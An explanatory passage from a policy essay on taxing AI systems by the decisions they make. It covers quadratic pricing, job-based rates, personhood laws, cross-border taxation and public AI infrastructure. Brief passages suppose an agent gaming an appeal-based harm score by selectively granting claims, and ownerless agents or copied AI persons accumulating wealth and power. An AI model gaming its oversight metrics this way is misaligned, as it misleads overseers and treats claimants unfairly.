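The woman therefore buys five votes for $25. Each neighbour buys a quarter of a vote for about six cents, and together they have 5.25 votes and defeat the project. The side with more at stake wins because people buy votes in proportion to their stakes. They do so only when the price is quadratic. If votes cost the cube of their number, someone with four times as much at stake would buy only twice as many.

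The proof needs several conditions. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, consider a choice between two options with many voters. Each voter acts alone and knows what the outcome is worth to her, but only the distribution of what it is worth to others. According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), the main requirement is that voters agree on the chance that an extra vote will change the outcome.

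Lalley and Weyl show that this is never exactly true. If most voters lean one way, a rare extremist on the other side may find it worth buying enough votes to overturn the result alone. But in their model the chance that such an extremist exists roughly halves each time the electorate doubles, so the resulting loss disappears as the electorate grows.

The decision tax doesn't fit these conditions well. A handful of companies may run most of the powerful AI systems in a country, and Posner and Weyl warn that in a small group quadratic voting can fail much as a flat price does, though their simulations suggest that a few dozen voters are usually enough. More importantly, no one buys influence against the welfare contractor. Quadratic voting works because the neighbours can buy votes against the project, whereas claimants buy nothing and the contractor's agent rules on their claims regardless.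 The efficiency result therefore doesn't justify any particular rate for a decision tax, but it does support the idea that a flat price lets the party with the most to gain take all the influence, while a rising price makes the last part of that influence the most expensive.

Wealth is another difficulty. Posner and Weyl accept that rich people will pay more than poor people for the same non-financial benefit, because a dollar matters less to the rich. They argue that quadratic voting would at least block schemes that only move money from the poor to the rich. A very profitable AI company could still treat the charge as an ordinary business expense and keep buying influence.

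### False identities

Quadratic pricing is even easier to avoid by splitting than the invented schedule is over some ranges. If an operator divides v points equally among n companies, the total charge is

n × (v/n)² = v²/n.

Splitting one company into ten would cut the total tax to a tenth, and splitting it into a hundred would cut it to a hundredth. If the rate were set so that the original welfare contractor paid $45,900, ten shell companies would pay $4,590 in total and a hundred would pay $459.

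Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimates that in an electorate the size of California's, a person who secretly voted under one or two dozen false identities could make a significant difference if nobody expected it. If other voters knew about the fraud, they would buy more votes in response, and the cheat might need hundreds of thousands of identities. Weyl reached these estimates by approximation rather than full proof.

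People who collude get the same discount as a person with false identities. Weyl estimates that three to seven of the most extreme voters could distort a California-sized vote if they cooperated perfectly and nobody expected it. But each of them would be tempted to let the others pay, so he estimates that on a lopsided question the group would need nearly a hundred members. The authorities would be more likely to detect a group that large.

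These safeguards are weaker for AI systems. Ten companies with one owner have no reason to cheat each other, and copies of one agent can agree on a plan without meeting in secret. An operator can also create twelve agents in a few seconds, without inventing the plausible name and address that each false voter needs. A quadratic decision tax would therefore depend even more than the banded tax on knowing who owned each company and agent.

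### A rate based mainly on jobs

Syed and colleagues have published the most detailed formula for a variable rate. In their September 2026 design, CivicDividendOS, each machine has an activity passport that lists its owner, identifier, energy and computing use, safety class and model origin. Those entries would give a tax office much of what it needs to add up points by owner or by model.

The ledger then has to split the value of each job between people and machines, and Syed and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate the shares. A firm could switch off the model and measure how much output falls, or use the Shapley value, which divided the profits in the café example. It could also compare its inputs and output statistically with those of other firms. Syed and colleagues accept that the shares will be approximate when people and software work closely together.

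The owner pays a rate on the value that AI and robots add, after allowed costs. To set that rate, the formula starts from a baseline, multiplies each of these measures by its own weight and adds or subtracts the result. The rate can't fall below zero:

| Raises the rate | Lowers the rate |
|---|---|
| Replacement of workers | Technology that makes staff more productive |
| Market concentration | Retraining |
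| Local burden of job losses | Shares for a wide range of employees |
| Environmental cost of computing | New kinds of human jobs |
| Lost payroll tax | |

In the worked example, a city delivery firm has replaced most of its 100 dispatchers and drivers. It now has 30 human couriers, 40 AI dispatch agents and 50 delivery robots, and adds $1 million of value a month. In the ledger, AI accounts for 25% of this value and robots for 30%, a total of $550,000. Subtracting $50,000 of allowed costs leaves a tax base of $500,000.

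The baseline rate is 12%. The firm has cut 70 of its 100 jobs, so it has a displacement score of 0.70, which a weight of 8% turns into an extra 5.6 percentage points. Retraining 40 of the displaced workers takes off 3 points, and a better safety record takes off another 2:

12% + 5.6% − 3% − 2% = 12.6%.

The firm owes 12.6% of $500,000, or $63,000 for the month.

The rate depends mostly on what happens to workers. Three of the five measures that raise it concern lost jobs or their consequences, and all four that lower it concern workers. The safety reduction is odd because Syed and colleagues enter fewer traffic accidents as a negative environmental cost of computing.

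The example leaves out market concentration and doesn't give the firm's share of the delivery market. If the firm controlled every delivery in the city, it might get the highest possible concentration score of one. With the same 8% weight as displacement, that score would bring the rate to 20.6% and the tax to $103,000. These figures are invented, since Syed and colleagues don't say how to score concentration or how much weight to give it.

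Without a measure of how many decisions a firm makes, the formula can set a lower rate for a firm with more power. Suppose a government creates a new benefit and hires a contractor whose AI rules on every claim from the first day. No caseworker loses a job, so the contractor's displacement score is zero. A contractor that took over half the claims for an existing benefit of similar size, and dismissed the caseworkers who had handled them, would pay a higher rate while deciding fewer cases.

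The rate also doesn't rise with the size of the tax base. A firm with ten times the AI value added pays ten times the tax if its other scores stay the same, so firms have less reason to split into shell companies. Syed and colleagues still expect some firms to break automated work into small pieces to qualify for credits, or to describe job-cutting software as a tool that helps workers. They would use the passport data to catch this.

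For firms that work across borders, Syed and colleagues would divide the tax base among countries according to where the system's usage, revenue, users and physical operations are. Each of these four measures has a weight, and the weights add up to one. If all four counted equally, and the welfare contractor had everything except its physical operations in the ministry's country, that country could tax 75% of the base. Syed and colleagues don't propose values for the weights, and each country would have a reason to favour the measure on which it scored highest.

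The paper describes a simulation with 10,000 varied households that would compare its proposed scheme with six alternatives over fifty years. It reports that the scheme protects workers without stopping innovation, and that it steadies public revenue and holds down poverty if wages' share of the economy falls by more than 40%. But it gives no numbers for these findings, so readers can't tell how large the effects are. The design is a useful list of what a variable rate might include, but it offers almost no evidence about how high that rate should be.

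### Harvesting an AI's capital

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) can derive an exact rate because it models a much simpler and more extreme economy, in which an AI owns all the capital and makes all the investment decisions. Ordinary taxes on wages and purchases raise nothing, because people earn no wages and the AI buys nothing that people consume. The government's only option is to tax the AI's capital and give people the proceeds.

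Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. A heavy harvest gives people more this year but leaves a smaller tree for next year. In the model, each year goes as follows:

1. The AI's capital produces output, which the model counts together with the capital that is left after wear and tear.
2. The AI spends a fixed share of the total on its own goals, and the government can't tax this part.
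3. The government takes a share τ of the rest, and people consume it.
4. The AI reinvests what remains.

The best rate depends on β, the value people put on consumption a year from now compared with consumption today. If β is 0.96, they count next year's consumption as worth 4% less. Korinek and Lockwood assume that people's welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount of welfare. Leaving out terms that the tax can't change, people's welfare over all future years is then

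ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)².

The first term rises with the tax because people consume more of each harvest. The second falls because the tax slows the AI's growth. Their sum is highest when

τ = 1 − β.

With β at 0.96, the rate is 4%. If people cared more about the future and β were 0.99, the rate would be 1%, because they would rather let the capital grow. If β were 0.90, it would be 10%. The AI's productivity and goals drop out of the formula, but only because of the logarithms. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a case where people are less willing to accept low consumption now in return for more later. In that case, if the capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best rate is about 11%. Changing one assumption nearly triples the answer, so 4% is an illustration rather than a recommended rate for any real AI company.

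A 4% tax on all of an AI's capital can take a much larger share of its gain for the year. If the AI starts with $1 trillion and has $1.2 trillion after a year's production and its own spending, the tax takes $48 billion, or 24% of the $200 billion gain.

The model leaves out much of what makes AI hard to tax, such as the possibility that it moves its capital abroad, splits itself up or lobbies for a lower rate. The AI has the same kind of logarithmic preferences as people, so the tax never changes the share of its output it spends on its own goals, although slower growth leaves it less to spend in later years. The model has only one representative person, so it can't show who gets the money, and it gives no weight to the AI's own welfare. Korinek and Lockwood say they study taxes as a way to raise revenue, not to steer behaviour, and they oppose taxing computing power for revenue while people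 still consume most of what the economy produces.

The harvesting tax is also proportional, so an AI with ten times the capital pays the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood would, however, add heavier taxes on excess profits, such as those from market power, when officials can identify them. In principle the government could take nearly all of these profits without discouraging investment, since the company would have invested anyway, but they are hard to tell from a fair reward for risk.

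Above all, a harvesting tax and a decision tax would serve different purposes. With a 4% tax in the example above, the AI's capital still grows by 15% a year and doubles about every five years. To stop it growing, the government would have to take a sixth of the total each year. That would raise $200 billion in the first year instead of $48 billion, but the revenue would then stay flat, and after eleven years the 4% tax would be raising more. People who wanted the most revenue from the AI over time would choose the lower rate, while people who feared its power might choose the higher one and accept being poorer later.

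## Who would pay, and to which country

The harvesting tax assumes an AI that owns capital and owes tax on it, which no real AI can do. TaxProf Blog's *Harpaz Presents Artificial Intelligence and Taxpayer Entity Today at Case Western* (2025), which summarises an article by the tax scholar Assaf Harpaz, explains that even the most advanced models are not income taxpayers under US law, because they are neither individuals nor separate business entities. A decision tax could make the AI itself a taxpayer, or it could charge someone who already pays tax, such as the welfare contractor.

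### Making the AI the taxpayer

Avi-Yonah and colleagues would make the AI a legal person, like a company. They treat personhood as a practical tool that doesn't depend on being human or conscious. American companies gained it gradually. They could hold land and sign contracts from early on, but at various times in the 1800s a company could not commit a crime, own another company or owe damages for negligence. An AI agent with an account can sign contracts and pay bills, which makes it better suited to legal personhood than a tree, which can do neither, however much it deserves protection.

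In an interview with the University of Michigan's law school, Avi-Yonah describes how this might work. An agent would get just enough legal personality to open a bank account, and an instruction to maximise the money in it by lawful means. The government or an independent nonprofit would set the agent's harm score, and its tax rate would depend on that score, so it would have a reason to avoid harm.

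Avi-Yonah prefers this to raising the ordinary corporate tax. Big technology companies have long avoided that tax by moving profits abroad, and most also earn money from things other than AI. A higher rate aimed at Google's chatbot would also apply to its search advertising profits.

Avi-Yonah and colleagues propose a rule to keep an AI's income separate from its owner's. Owners would be fully liable for any harm their AI did, even if they had not been careless, unless they put it in a company with no other assets. The researchers expect this to persuade practically every owner to use such a company, though the law could also require it. The taxpayer would be the AI, not the company, so that legislators could write separate tax rules for AIs.

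Once an AI has its own company, there seems to be little need to make the AI a legal person as well. The company is already a legal person and a taxpayer, and legislators can write special rules for one kind of company. Britain, for instance, charges banks a levy that other companies don't pay.

The tax scholar Xavier Oberson starts from the principle that people should pay tax according to their means. As Avi-Yonah and colleagues report, he argues that an AI could become a taxpayer once it has an "electronic ability to pay", whether or not the law treats it as a person for any other purpose. The welfare agent has no such ability, because the ministry pays the contractor. Some proposals would instead assign the AI a notional income, such as the wages of the people it replaces. If the agent does the work of a thousand caseworkers who each earned $50,000, its notional income is $50 million,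 five times what the contractor earned in the earlier example.

Michael Ahn, whose Brookings proposal would combine a robot tax with legal personality, admits that governments already tax equipment without making it a legal person. He argues that personality would make the basis of the tax clearer and fairer by recognising that machines create value. He is wrong to say that economics has so far credited only human labour with creating value, since most economists gave up the labour theory of value in the late nineteenth century. A mill owner also pays tax on what looms add to profits without anyone having to recognise the looms as creators of value.

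Christina Dimitropoulou, who has written a book on robot taxation, objects that personhood for tax purposes alone would be more trouble to administer than it is worth. If each of the contractor's 300 agents were a taxpayer, for example, there would be 300 tax returns, and someone would have to price every piece of work one agent did for another to determine what each had earned.

Avi-Yonah and colleagues reply that personhood would have other uses. It could help settle who is liable when an AI does harm and who owns what it invents, and existing tax rules would apply to AI by default, so legislators wouldn't have to write new ones. This is a good reply if AI personhood would be useful in other areas of law. If it wouldn't, the tax alone has to justify creating it. Tax law can also work without personhood. In the United States, a dead person's estate can owe income tax, and an executor files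 the return. A government could similarly give each AI system a tax number and name a human to file for it.

### Whether a tax can motivate an AI

Another objection is that a tax can't influence a machine, because a machine has no money or interests of its own. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) answers that companies aren't conscious, yet they respond to fines. It accepts that they respond because people inside them fear lawsuits, prison and angry shareholders. But an AI agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court that could take these away would have some influence over it. The article adds that nobody knows yet whether this would work, and that today's language models probably shouldn't be legal persons.

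Taxing the welfare agent itself wouldn't work, because paying tax doesn't change the model's parameters. The agent would behave differently only if the contractor mentioned the tax in its instructions or used it in training, and the contractor would do that only if the tax cost it money. Avi-Yonah and colleagues accept that their real target is the behaviour of the corporation that owns the AI.

Giving the agent a reason to protect its own bank balance might even make its rulings worse. If the harm score counts successful appeals, the agent, unlike a caseworker on a fixed salary, would have a financial reason to improve its score by granting the doubtful claims of people who seem likely to appeal and refusing everyone else's.

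Making AIs legal persons also seems an odd way to limit their power. AI Frontiers warns that an AI with the right to own property and control companies might accumulate wealth and political influence, and that a firm could create large numbers of digital persons by copying one. A legal status that imposed only a duty to pay tax would carry less of this risk, but it would still have to give the AI a right to hold money so that it could pay.

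### Shell companies that can't pay

A more immediate problem with the separate-company rule is that the company may be unable to pay for the harm its agent causes. Suppose the contractor puts its agent in a separate company with $1 million in the bank, and the agent wrongly refuses $200 million in benefits. The claimants sue and win, but they get half a cent for each dollar they lost. The company closes, and the contractor keeps the profits from earlier years.

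The claimants could also seize the AI itself, which might be valuable, unless the contractor kept the model in another company and licensed it to the one that makes the rulings. The licence fees would drain the ruling company's income, so a tax on the AI's income would raise little. A decision tax would be due even if the company made no profit, but a company with no money couldn't pay it.

Avi-Yonah and colleagues compare their rule to how companies limited liability by separating asbestos businesses from the rest of their assets. They use the comparison to show that owners would respond to the incentive, but it also shows what the victims might lose. In 2017 the American manufacturer Georgia-Pacific moved its asbestos liabilities into a new company, Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy about three months later. The bankruptcy court then halted asbestos lawsuits against Georgia-Pacific as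 well as Bestwall.

One solution is to require the agent's company to hold a minimum amount of capital, as banks must. If it held $50 million, the claimants would recover a quarter of their losses. But small contractors couldn't raise that much, so a fixed minimum would leave the market to a few large ones, which is the kind of concentration the tax is supposed to prevent. It would be better to set the minimum as a percentage of the benefit claims an agent decides. At 0.5%, the welfare contractor with $10 billion in claims would still need $50 million, while a contractor with $200 million in claims would need only $1 million.

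The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill, would instead let people sue the parent of an AI company if they showed that the parent had deliberately given it too little money to pay damages, that the corporate structure hid who was responsible, or that the parent made the decisions itself while using layers of companies to avoid liability. This would help some claimants, but they would have to prove their case in court after the harm was done. A minimum capital rule applies before any harm occurs and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

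The law could also require insurance for agents, as it does for cars. An insurer would have reason to inspect the agent and charge more for an error-prone one. It might also refuse to cover an agent if a single fault could spoil five million rulings. Liability insurance pays victims rather than the treasury, but customs bonds work similarly for taxes. American importers generally have to buy one, and the company that issues it pays the duty if the importer doesn't. At a hypothetical premium of 2%, a bond for the $409,000 in decision tax from the first example would cost about $8,000 a year.

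For the tax itself, withholding is probably simpler. The ministry would deduct the tax from the contractor's fee and send it to the treasury, so it wouldn't matter if the contractor was a shell company in another country. From 2016 to 2025, India required businesses that bought online advertising from foreign companies to withhold 6% of the price.

A progressive rate makes withholding harder. A bank that buys 50,000 loan decisions from a vendor doesn't know how many the vendor sells to other banks, so it can't tell which rate applies. It could withhold at a flat rate and leave the vendor to settle the difference at the end of the year, as many employees do with income tax. Withholding also requires a payment to withhold from. Most social media feeds are free to use, so the tax office would have to collect from the advertisers or the platform.

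### Agents that nobody owns

The economist Tyler Cowen points out in Marginal Revolution's *At what rate should we tax AI workers?* that AI agents can create other agents, so some AI income may have no human or corporate owner to tax. If governments let these agents work tax-free, "like honeybees do", people would have a reason to stop owning their agents. Someone could pay for an agent, deduct the cost as a business expense, tell the agent to run much of the business, and then renounce ownership. The agent would keep working for its former owner, who would get its services tax-free.

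This way of avoiding tax depends on the agent staying loyal without an owner. Cowen notes that the better people get at alignment, or making AI do what they want, the easier the avoidance becomes. He suggests taxing the agents' own labour, perhaps at a higher rate than people's because agents don't enjoy leisure, but not so high that they have little left to invest in improving themselves.

A decision tax is harder to avoid by renouncing an agent than an income tax is. If the contractor renounced the welfare agent but the ministry kept using it to rule on claims, the tax office could charge the ministry. Legislators could also ignore a renunciation by anyone who still benefits from the agent. Cowen worries most about services such as answering emails and improving a firm's software. These mostly aren't decisions about other people, so the tax wouldn't cover them.

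An agent that works for nobody is harder to tax. One might run an online marketplace, take its fees in cryptocurrency and ban sellers who break its rules. Maritime law offers a partial answer, because it lets a court seize a ship for certain debts without first finding its owner. A court could likewise order a cloud company to stop hosting the agent, or a bank to freeze its account. Neither order would work if the agent ran on private servers and held its own cryptocurrency, but a tax demand addressed to the agent as a legal person wouldn't work then either.

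### Taxing the operator instead

Most proposals charge a company. France's tax on cancelled orders falls on the trading firm, though an algorithm cancels the orders. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that generative AI firms pay a one-time tax in shares, which would make the public a part owner. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank, lists a public stake in AI companies among the things Congress could acquire through its taxing power. Ramzanali puts even AI personhood under taxes that AI companies and their business customers would pay.

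Avi-Yonah objects to public shareholding because the government would have too much power over the companies and too little information to use it well. The objection doesn't apply to a decision tax on operators, which would give the government money and records but no vote on how a company is run.

Several firms could count as the operator. One may have developed the model, another may have adapted it for welfare claims, and the ministry uses the result. Ahn notes that taxing manufacturers could slow the development of technology, while taxing the businesses that use it would raise their costs but might make them think harder about what to automate. The contractor is the natural choice to pay a decision tax because it knows how many rulings its agent makes. The model's developer may not know that the agent handles welfare claims. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Avi-Yonah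 and colleagues discuss, make a similar argument about damages. They compare people who use AI to employers, who are often liable for what their employees do at work.

Taxing the operator instead of the AI system itself sacrifices fairly little. The contractor would have to report each system's decisions separately, but the government can require that on a tax form without making the system a legal person. The tax would miss agents that work for nobody, though so would the alternatives. It would also do little if the ministry ran the agent itself, because the government would then be paying itself. The ministry might still notice the charge, but parliament could raise its budget to cover it. Making the ministry's agent a legal person wouldn't help, since the money would still come from the ministry.

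### Laws against AI personhood

Lawmakers have mostly moved away from AI personhood. In February 2017, the same European Parliament resolution that left out the robot tax suggested eventually giving the most advanced robots a special legal status, under which they would have to pay for any damage they caused. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) quotes the resolution's phrase for this, "status of electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the European Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, using or interfering with them. A revised EU directive that applies from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable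 for its defects.

In the United States, AI Frontiers counts bills against AI personhood in 12 states since 2022, and four states that have enacted bans. The count of four needs some qualification. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, explains that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban from its bill before passing it and kept only a general definition of "person" for interpreting statutes. The original bill would also have denied personhood to corporations. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, Tennessee's law likewise works through the definition of "person", from which it excludes AI, software and "any type of machine". The table shows these laws and some of the bills:

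| State | Effect on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting it personhood | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" without forbidding AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids public bodies to grant or recognise its personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes it from "person" in the state code | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny it personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 but did not become law |
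| Missouri | Would deny it personhood, property and liability | Died in 2026 |
| Ohio | Would deny it personhood, property and liability | Unlikely to pass in 2026 |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that it is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports the Oklahoma vote. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the state passed almost no AI rules that year and that the sponsor may bring back some of his ideas. The Missouri bill died after stalling in committee, according to Ungovr, partly because the Trump administration wanted states to leave AI to the federal government. In November, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that Ohio's lawmakers were running out of time before their December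 deadline. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, made the Kentucky proposal.

Many sponsors give religious reasons, and the early bills were aimed more at rivers and animals than at AI. But supporters also have a practical concern. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that lawmakers and legal experts fear companies would use AI personhood to avoid responsibility for what their systems do. The asbestos comparison makes this fear seem reasonable. The Regulatory Review objects that the laws are permanent while AI keeps changing, and suggests they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

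These laws would affect a tax on the AI itself but not one on its operator. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines personhood to include legal obligations as well as rights, and forbids any court, agency or legislative body in the state from granting personhood to AI or recognising it. A duty to pay state tax in the AI's own name looks like such an obligation, so Utah would probably have to amend the law before it could tax an AI directly. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged the law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026. Congress could still make AI a federal taxpayer despite a state ban.

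The Ohio bill and the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* would make it easier to tax the operator. Both would bar AI from owning property or holding a bank account, and would attribute everything it earned or managed to the people or organisations responsible for it, so nobody could claim that an AI's income had no owner.

### Where the tax would be due

Tax treaties usually let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office, branch or factory. Suppose the welfare agent's programmers live in Canada, the contractor has its registered office in Bermuda, and the agent runs on servers in Iceland. The ministry and all five million claimants are in Portugal. Under a typical treaty, Portugal couldn't tax the contractor's profits, even though all the agent's rulings take effect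 there.

The other three countries have weaker claims. The contractor chose Bermuda by filing some papers and could leave the same way. A cloud company can move the agent to servers in another country within minutes. The programmers may have finished their work before the agent made its first ruling. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax rules, says in its guidance that a server can count as a permanent establishment, but usually only if the company has the server at its own disposal. A firm that rents cloud computing normally doesn't. Self-driving cars are an exception, as Avi-Yonah and colleagues note, because the service involves a physical car in a particular place.

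The claimants can't easily move to another country to lower the contractor's tax. For this reason, Avi-Yonah and colleagues would let the countries where an AI's users are tax it. They add that a tax meant to remedy harm to users should go to the users' country. Irwin and colleagues would also tax tokens where the users are, and Syed and colleagues include users in their formula for dividing the tax base among countries.

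The user of an AI system and the people its decisions affect may live in different countries. If a German employer uses an AI system to screen applicants in India, a tax on power over other people should arguably go to India, where the applicants live. The rule would be easy to apply in principle because the employer has their addresses, but India would have little means of collecting the tax from a company that has no business there.

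Avi-Yonah and colleagues also argue that a tax on a new kind of person would escape the limits in existing tax treaties. Dimitropoulou disagrees, arguing that treating an AI as a person under the treaties would only reproduce the rules that already make its income hard to tax. A decision tax avoids much of this dispute, because treaties mostly cover taxes on income and wealth, and the number of rulings is neither. But treaties then wouldn't protect the contractor if two countries taxed the same ruling.

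Another problem is that a progressive rate can favor agents that work in many countries. Under the first invented schedule, a contractor with 50 million rulings in one country would owe $4,909,000. If it made a million rulings in each of fifty countries, it would owe each of them $9,000, or $450,000 in total, which is less than a tenth as much despite its wider reach.

Countries could prevent this by basing the rate on the worldwide number of rulings but taxing only those made at home. Some tax treaties let countries do this with personal income, by counting exempt foreign earnings when they set the rate on the rest. The average rate on 50 million rulings is about 9.8 cents per ruling, so each of the fifty countries would collect about $98,000. But each would need reliable figures from the other forty-nine, and a country that wanted to attract AI companies might not provide them.

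### Digital services taxes and Pillar One

Governments already have some experience taxing companies by where their users are. Since 2015, foreign companies selling digital services to EU consumers have had to charge value-added tax at the rate of the customer's country. They normally identify the country from details such as the billing address and IP address. Some customers hide their location, but the system collects a good deal of money.

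Digital services taxes apply the same idea to the revenue of large internet companies. Since April 2020, Britain has charged 2% of what search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. The National Audit Office found that the tax raised £358 million in its first year, about 30% more than forecast, and that five companies paid roughly 90% of it. Avi-Yonah and colleagues report that as many as fifteen of the thirty-seven OECD countries had adopted such taxes. The companies didn't necessarily bear the cost. Google added a 2% fee for advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised its charges to British sellers by the same percentage.

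The United States, where most of the companies are, has been the main obstacle. It prepared a 25% tariff on French cosmetics and handbags in response to France's 3% tax, but later suspended the tariff. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due. India had abolished its 6% levy that April. Britain kept its tax, so American pressure doesn't always succeed, but a smaller country planning a decision tax would have to take that pressure seriously.

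Pillar One was supposed to replace these taxes with an agreed system. Under the plan that more than 130 countries backed in 2021, a multinational with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10% would pay some tax wherever its customers or users were. The profit that a country could tax would be

25% × (profit − 10% of revenue) × the country's share of revenue.

Suppose a company has €30 billion in revenue, €9 billion in profit and 4% of its revenue in Portugal. Under Pillar One, Portugal could tax €60 million of the profit, which would raise €15 million at a 25% rate. A 3% digital services tax on the company's €1.2 billion of Portuguese revenue would raise €36 million. Pillar One would raise nothing from an AI company that made a loss, or from the welfare contractor, which is far too small.

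The OECD published a draft of its Pillar One treaty in October 2023, but countries missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. The treaty can take effect only if the countries that ratify it are home to enough of the affected companies, and they can't reach that threshold without the United States. In January 2025 Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States. A year later, the countries negotiating at the OECD agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of a separate global minimum tax. As of late 2026, the Pillar One treaty has not come into force. Governments can still impose digital services taxes on their own, and Ramzanali's October 2026 list of taxes that American governments could impose on AI companies includes one.

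Pillar One's detailed rules for locating users could still be useful. Avi-Yonah and colleagues suggest adopting them for a tax on AI, including for services whose income comes from advertisers in other countries. They also think other countries would probably copy an American tax on AI, as they copied American rules on how multinationals set prices between their own subsidiaries. They may be right, but Portugal could do little under this approach except wait for the United States to act.

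Taxing the operators of AI systems rather than their developers would make American retaliation less likely. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so the US government would probably see a foreign tax on models or their developers as another digital services tax. A tax on everyone who uses AI to decide welfare claims, loans or job applications would fall on companies within the taxing country, largely local banks, employers and contractors. American developers would still bear some of the cost if their customers bought less.

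## Spending the revenue on shared AI infrastructure

If governments can collect a decision tax from banks, employers and contractors, they still have to spend the money well. Under the proposal, they would spend it on public computers, open models and AI oversight, including agent registers, harm-reporting systems and inspectors.

Supporters of this spending can argue that companies profiting from common resources should pay something back, that access to computing power would let more people build AI systems and make decisions with them, and that oversight needs steady funding. Each reason supports only part of the spending.

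### Payment for common resources

AI companies trained their models on text, code and pictures that millions of people made, and built on decades of publicly funded research. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public fund, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, therefore treats AI as a public resource.

This is a good argument for charging the companies that train models, but a weaker one for charging the welfare contractor, which only rents a model. A publisher that generates romance novels owes more to earlier writers than the contractor does, yet it would pay no decision tax. If the contractor owes anything, it owes it to the people whose work went into the model, and very few of them would benefit from a public computing centre.

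The argument works better for services that operators themselves use. Car owners pay registration fees, for example, and the contractor could use an agent register to show ministries that it answers for its agent. But a fee that only covered the register's cost would probably be too small to discourage anyone from running a very large system.

### Public computing power

Governments in the United States and Europe already provide computing power for AI, mostly from ordinary budgets:

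| Programme | Money | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot, United States | Existing federal computers and company donations | Researchers and teachers at American institutions, and small firms with federal grants |
| Empire AI, New York | More than $400 million from the state, universities and donors | Researchers at member universities |
| AI Factories, European Union | More than €2.6 billion committed by October 2025 | Researchers, start-ups and other companies |
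| Isambard-AI, Britain | £225 million | Researchers and some companies |

The American pilot began in January 2024. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full programme, but Congress has not provided anything close to that. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which leads the pilot, invited bids to run a permanent operations centre for up to $35 million. Researchers apply by describing their projects, and reviewers choose among the applications.

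The EU had picked 19 sites for its AI Factories by October 2025. Small European companies can use them for free to develop new products. Within a few days of applying, they can get up to 5,000 hours on a graphics processor, the type of chip that most AI runs on. They can also apply for up to 50,000 hours, or for more through a longer review. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for much larger centres, called gigafactories, and the plan has since grown.

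An allowance of 50,000 hours is enough to adapt an existing model, but not to train a leading one. Meta used about 31 million hours, roughly 600 times as many, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Public computers can still produce useful models when a government concentrates its resources. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model trained on a public supercomputer.

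It is less clear that computing power would let more people make decisions. One server could handle all the welfare agent's claims, so a rival contractor mainly lacks a contract with the ministry and access to claimants' records. A university that wanted to check the agent could run 10,000 old claims through a similar model for about $300, at the token use and price assumed earlier, but it would have trouble getting the claims.

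Public computing does more to widen the choice of models. If only a few companies can afford to train good ones, every town that wants a welfare agent has to depend on one of those companies. A free public model would give the towns an alternative. But if they all adopted it, a flaw in it would affect all their rulings, as with the hiring software that many employers shared. Several modest public models might be better than one excellent one.

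### Infrastructure for AI agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe a different kind of shared infrastructure: technical systems and common rules, outside the agents, that shape how agents interact with the world. Their definition excludes computing power. They compare training an AI agent to a driving course, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. A city needs both, because even good drivers have to know who has right of way.

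Chan and colleagues divide this infrastructure by its purpose. The examples in the last column apply it to the welfare agent:

| Purpose | Tools | Use with the welfare agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute actions to agents and the people behind them | Links to a legal identity, certificates, agent IDs | Show that the contractor answers for a ruling |
| Shape agents' interactions | Separate channels for agents, oversight layers, communication rules, commitment devices | Send doubtful refusals to a caseworker before they take effect |
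| Detect and remedy harm | Incident reports, rollbacks | Restore benefits after a faulty update |

An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent. It can also link that copy to any agents it creates, so an investigator could trace a ruling through all 300 agents on the contractor's team. A certificate is a checkable claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval. An oversight layer detects actions that need attention and lets someone stop them. A commitment device, such as an escrow account, makes an agent keep a promise to another agent.

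These tools can fail or be misused. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing. In one study, sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Someone could also steal an agent's ID, or use records of its activity to find a valuable target. If the ministry could roll back any faulty update, the contractor would have less reason to test updates first. A rollback three months later also wouldn't help a claimant whose landlord had already evicted her.

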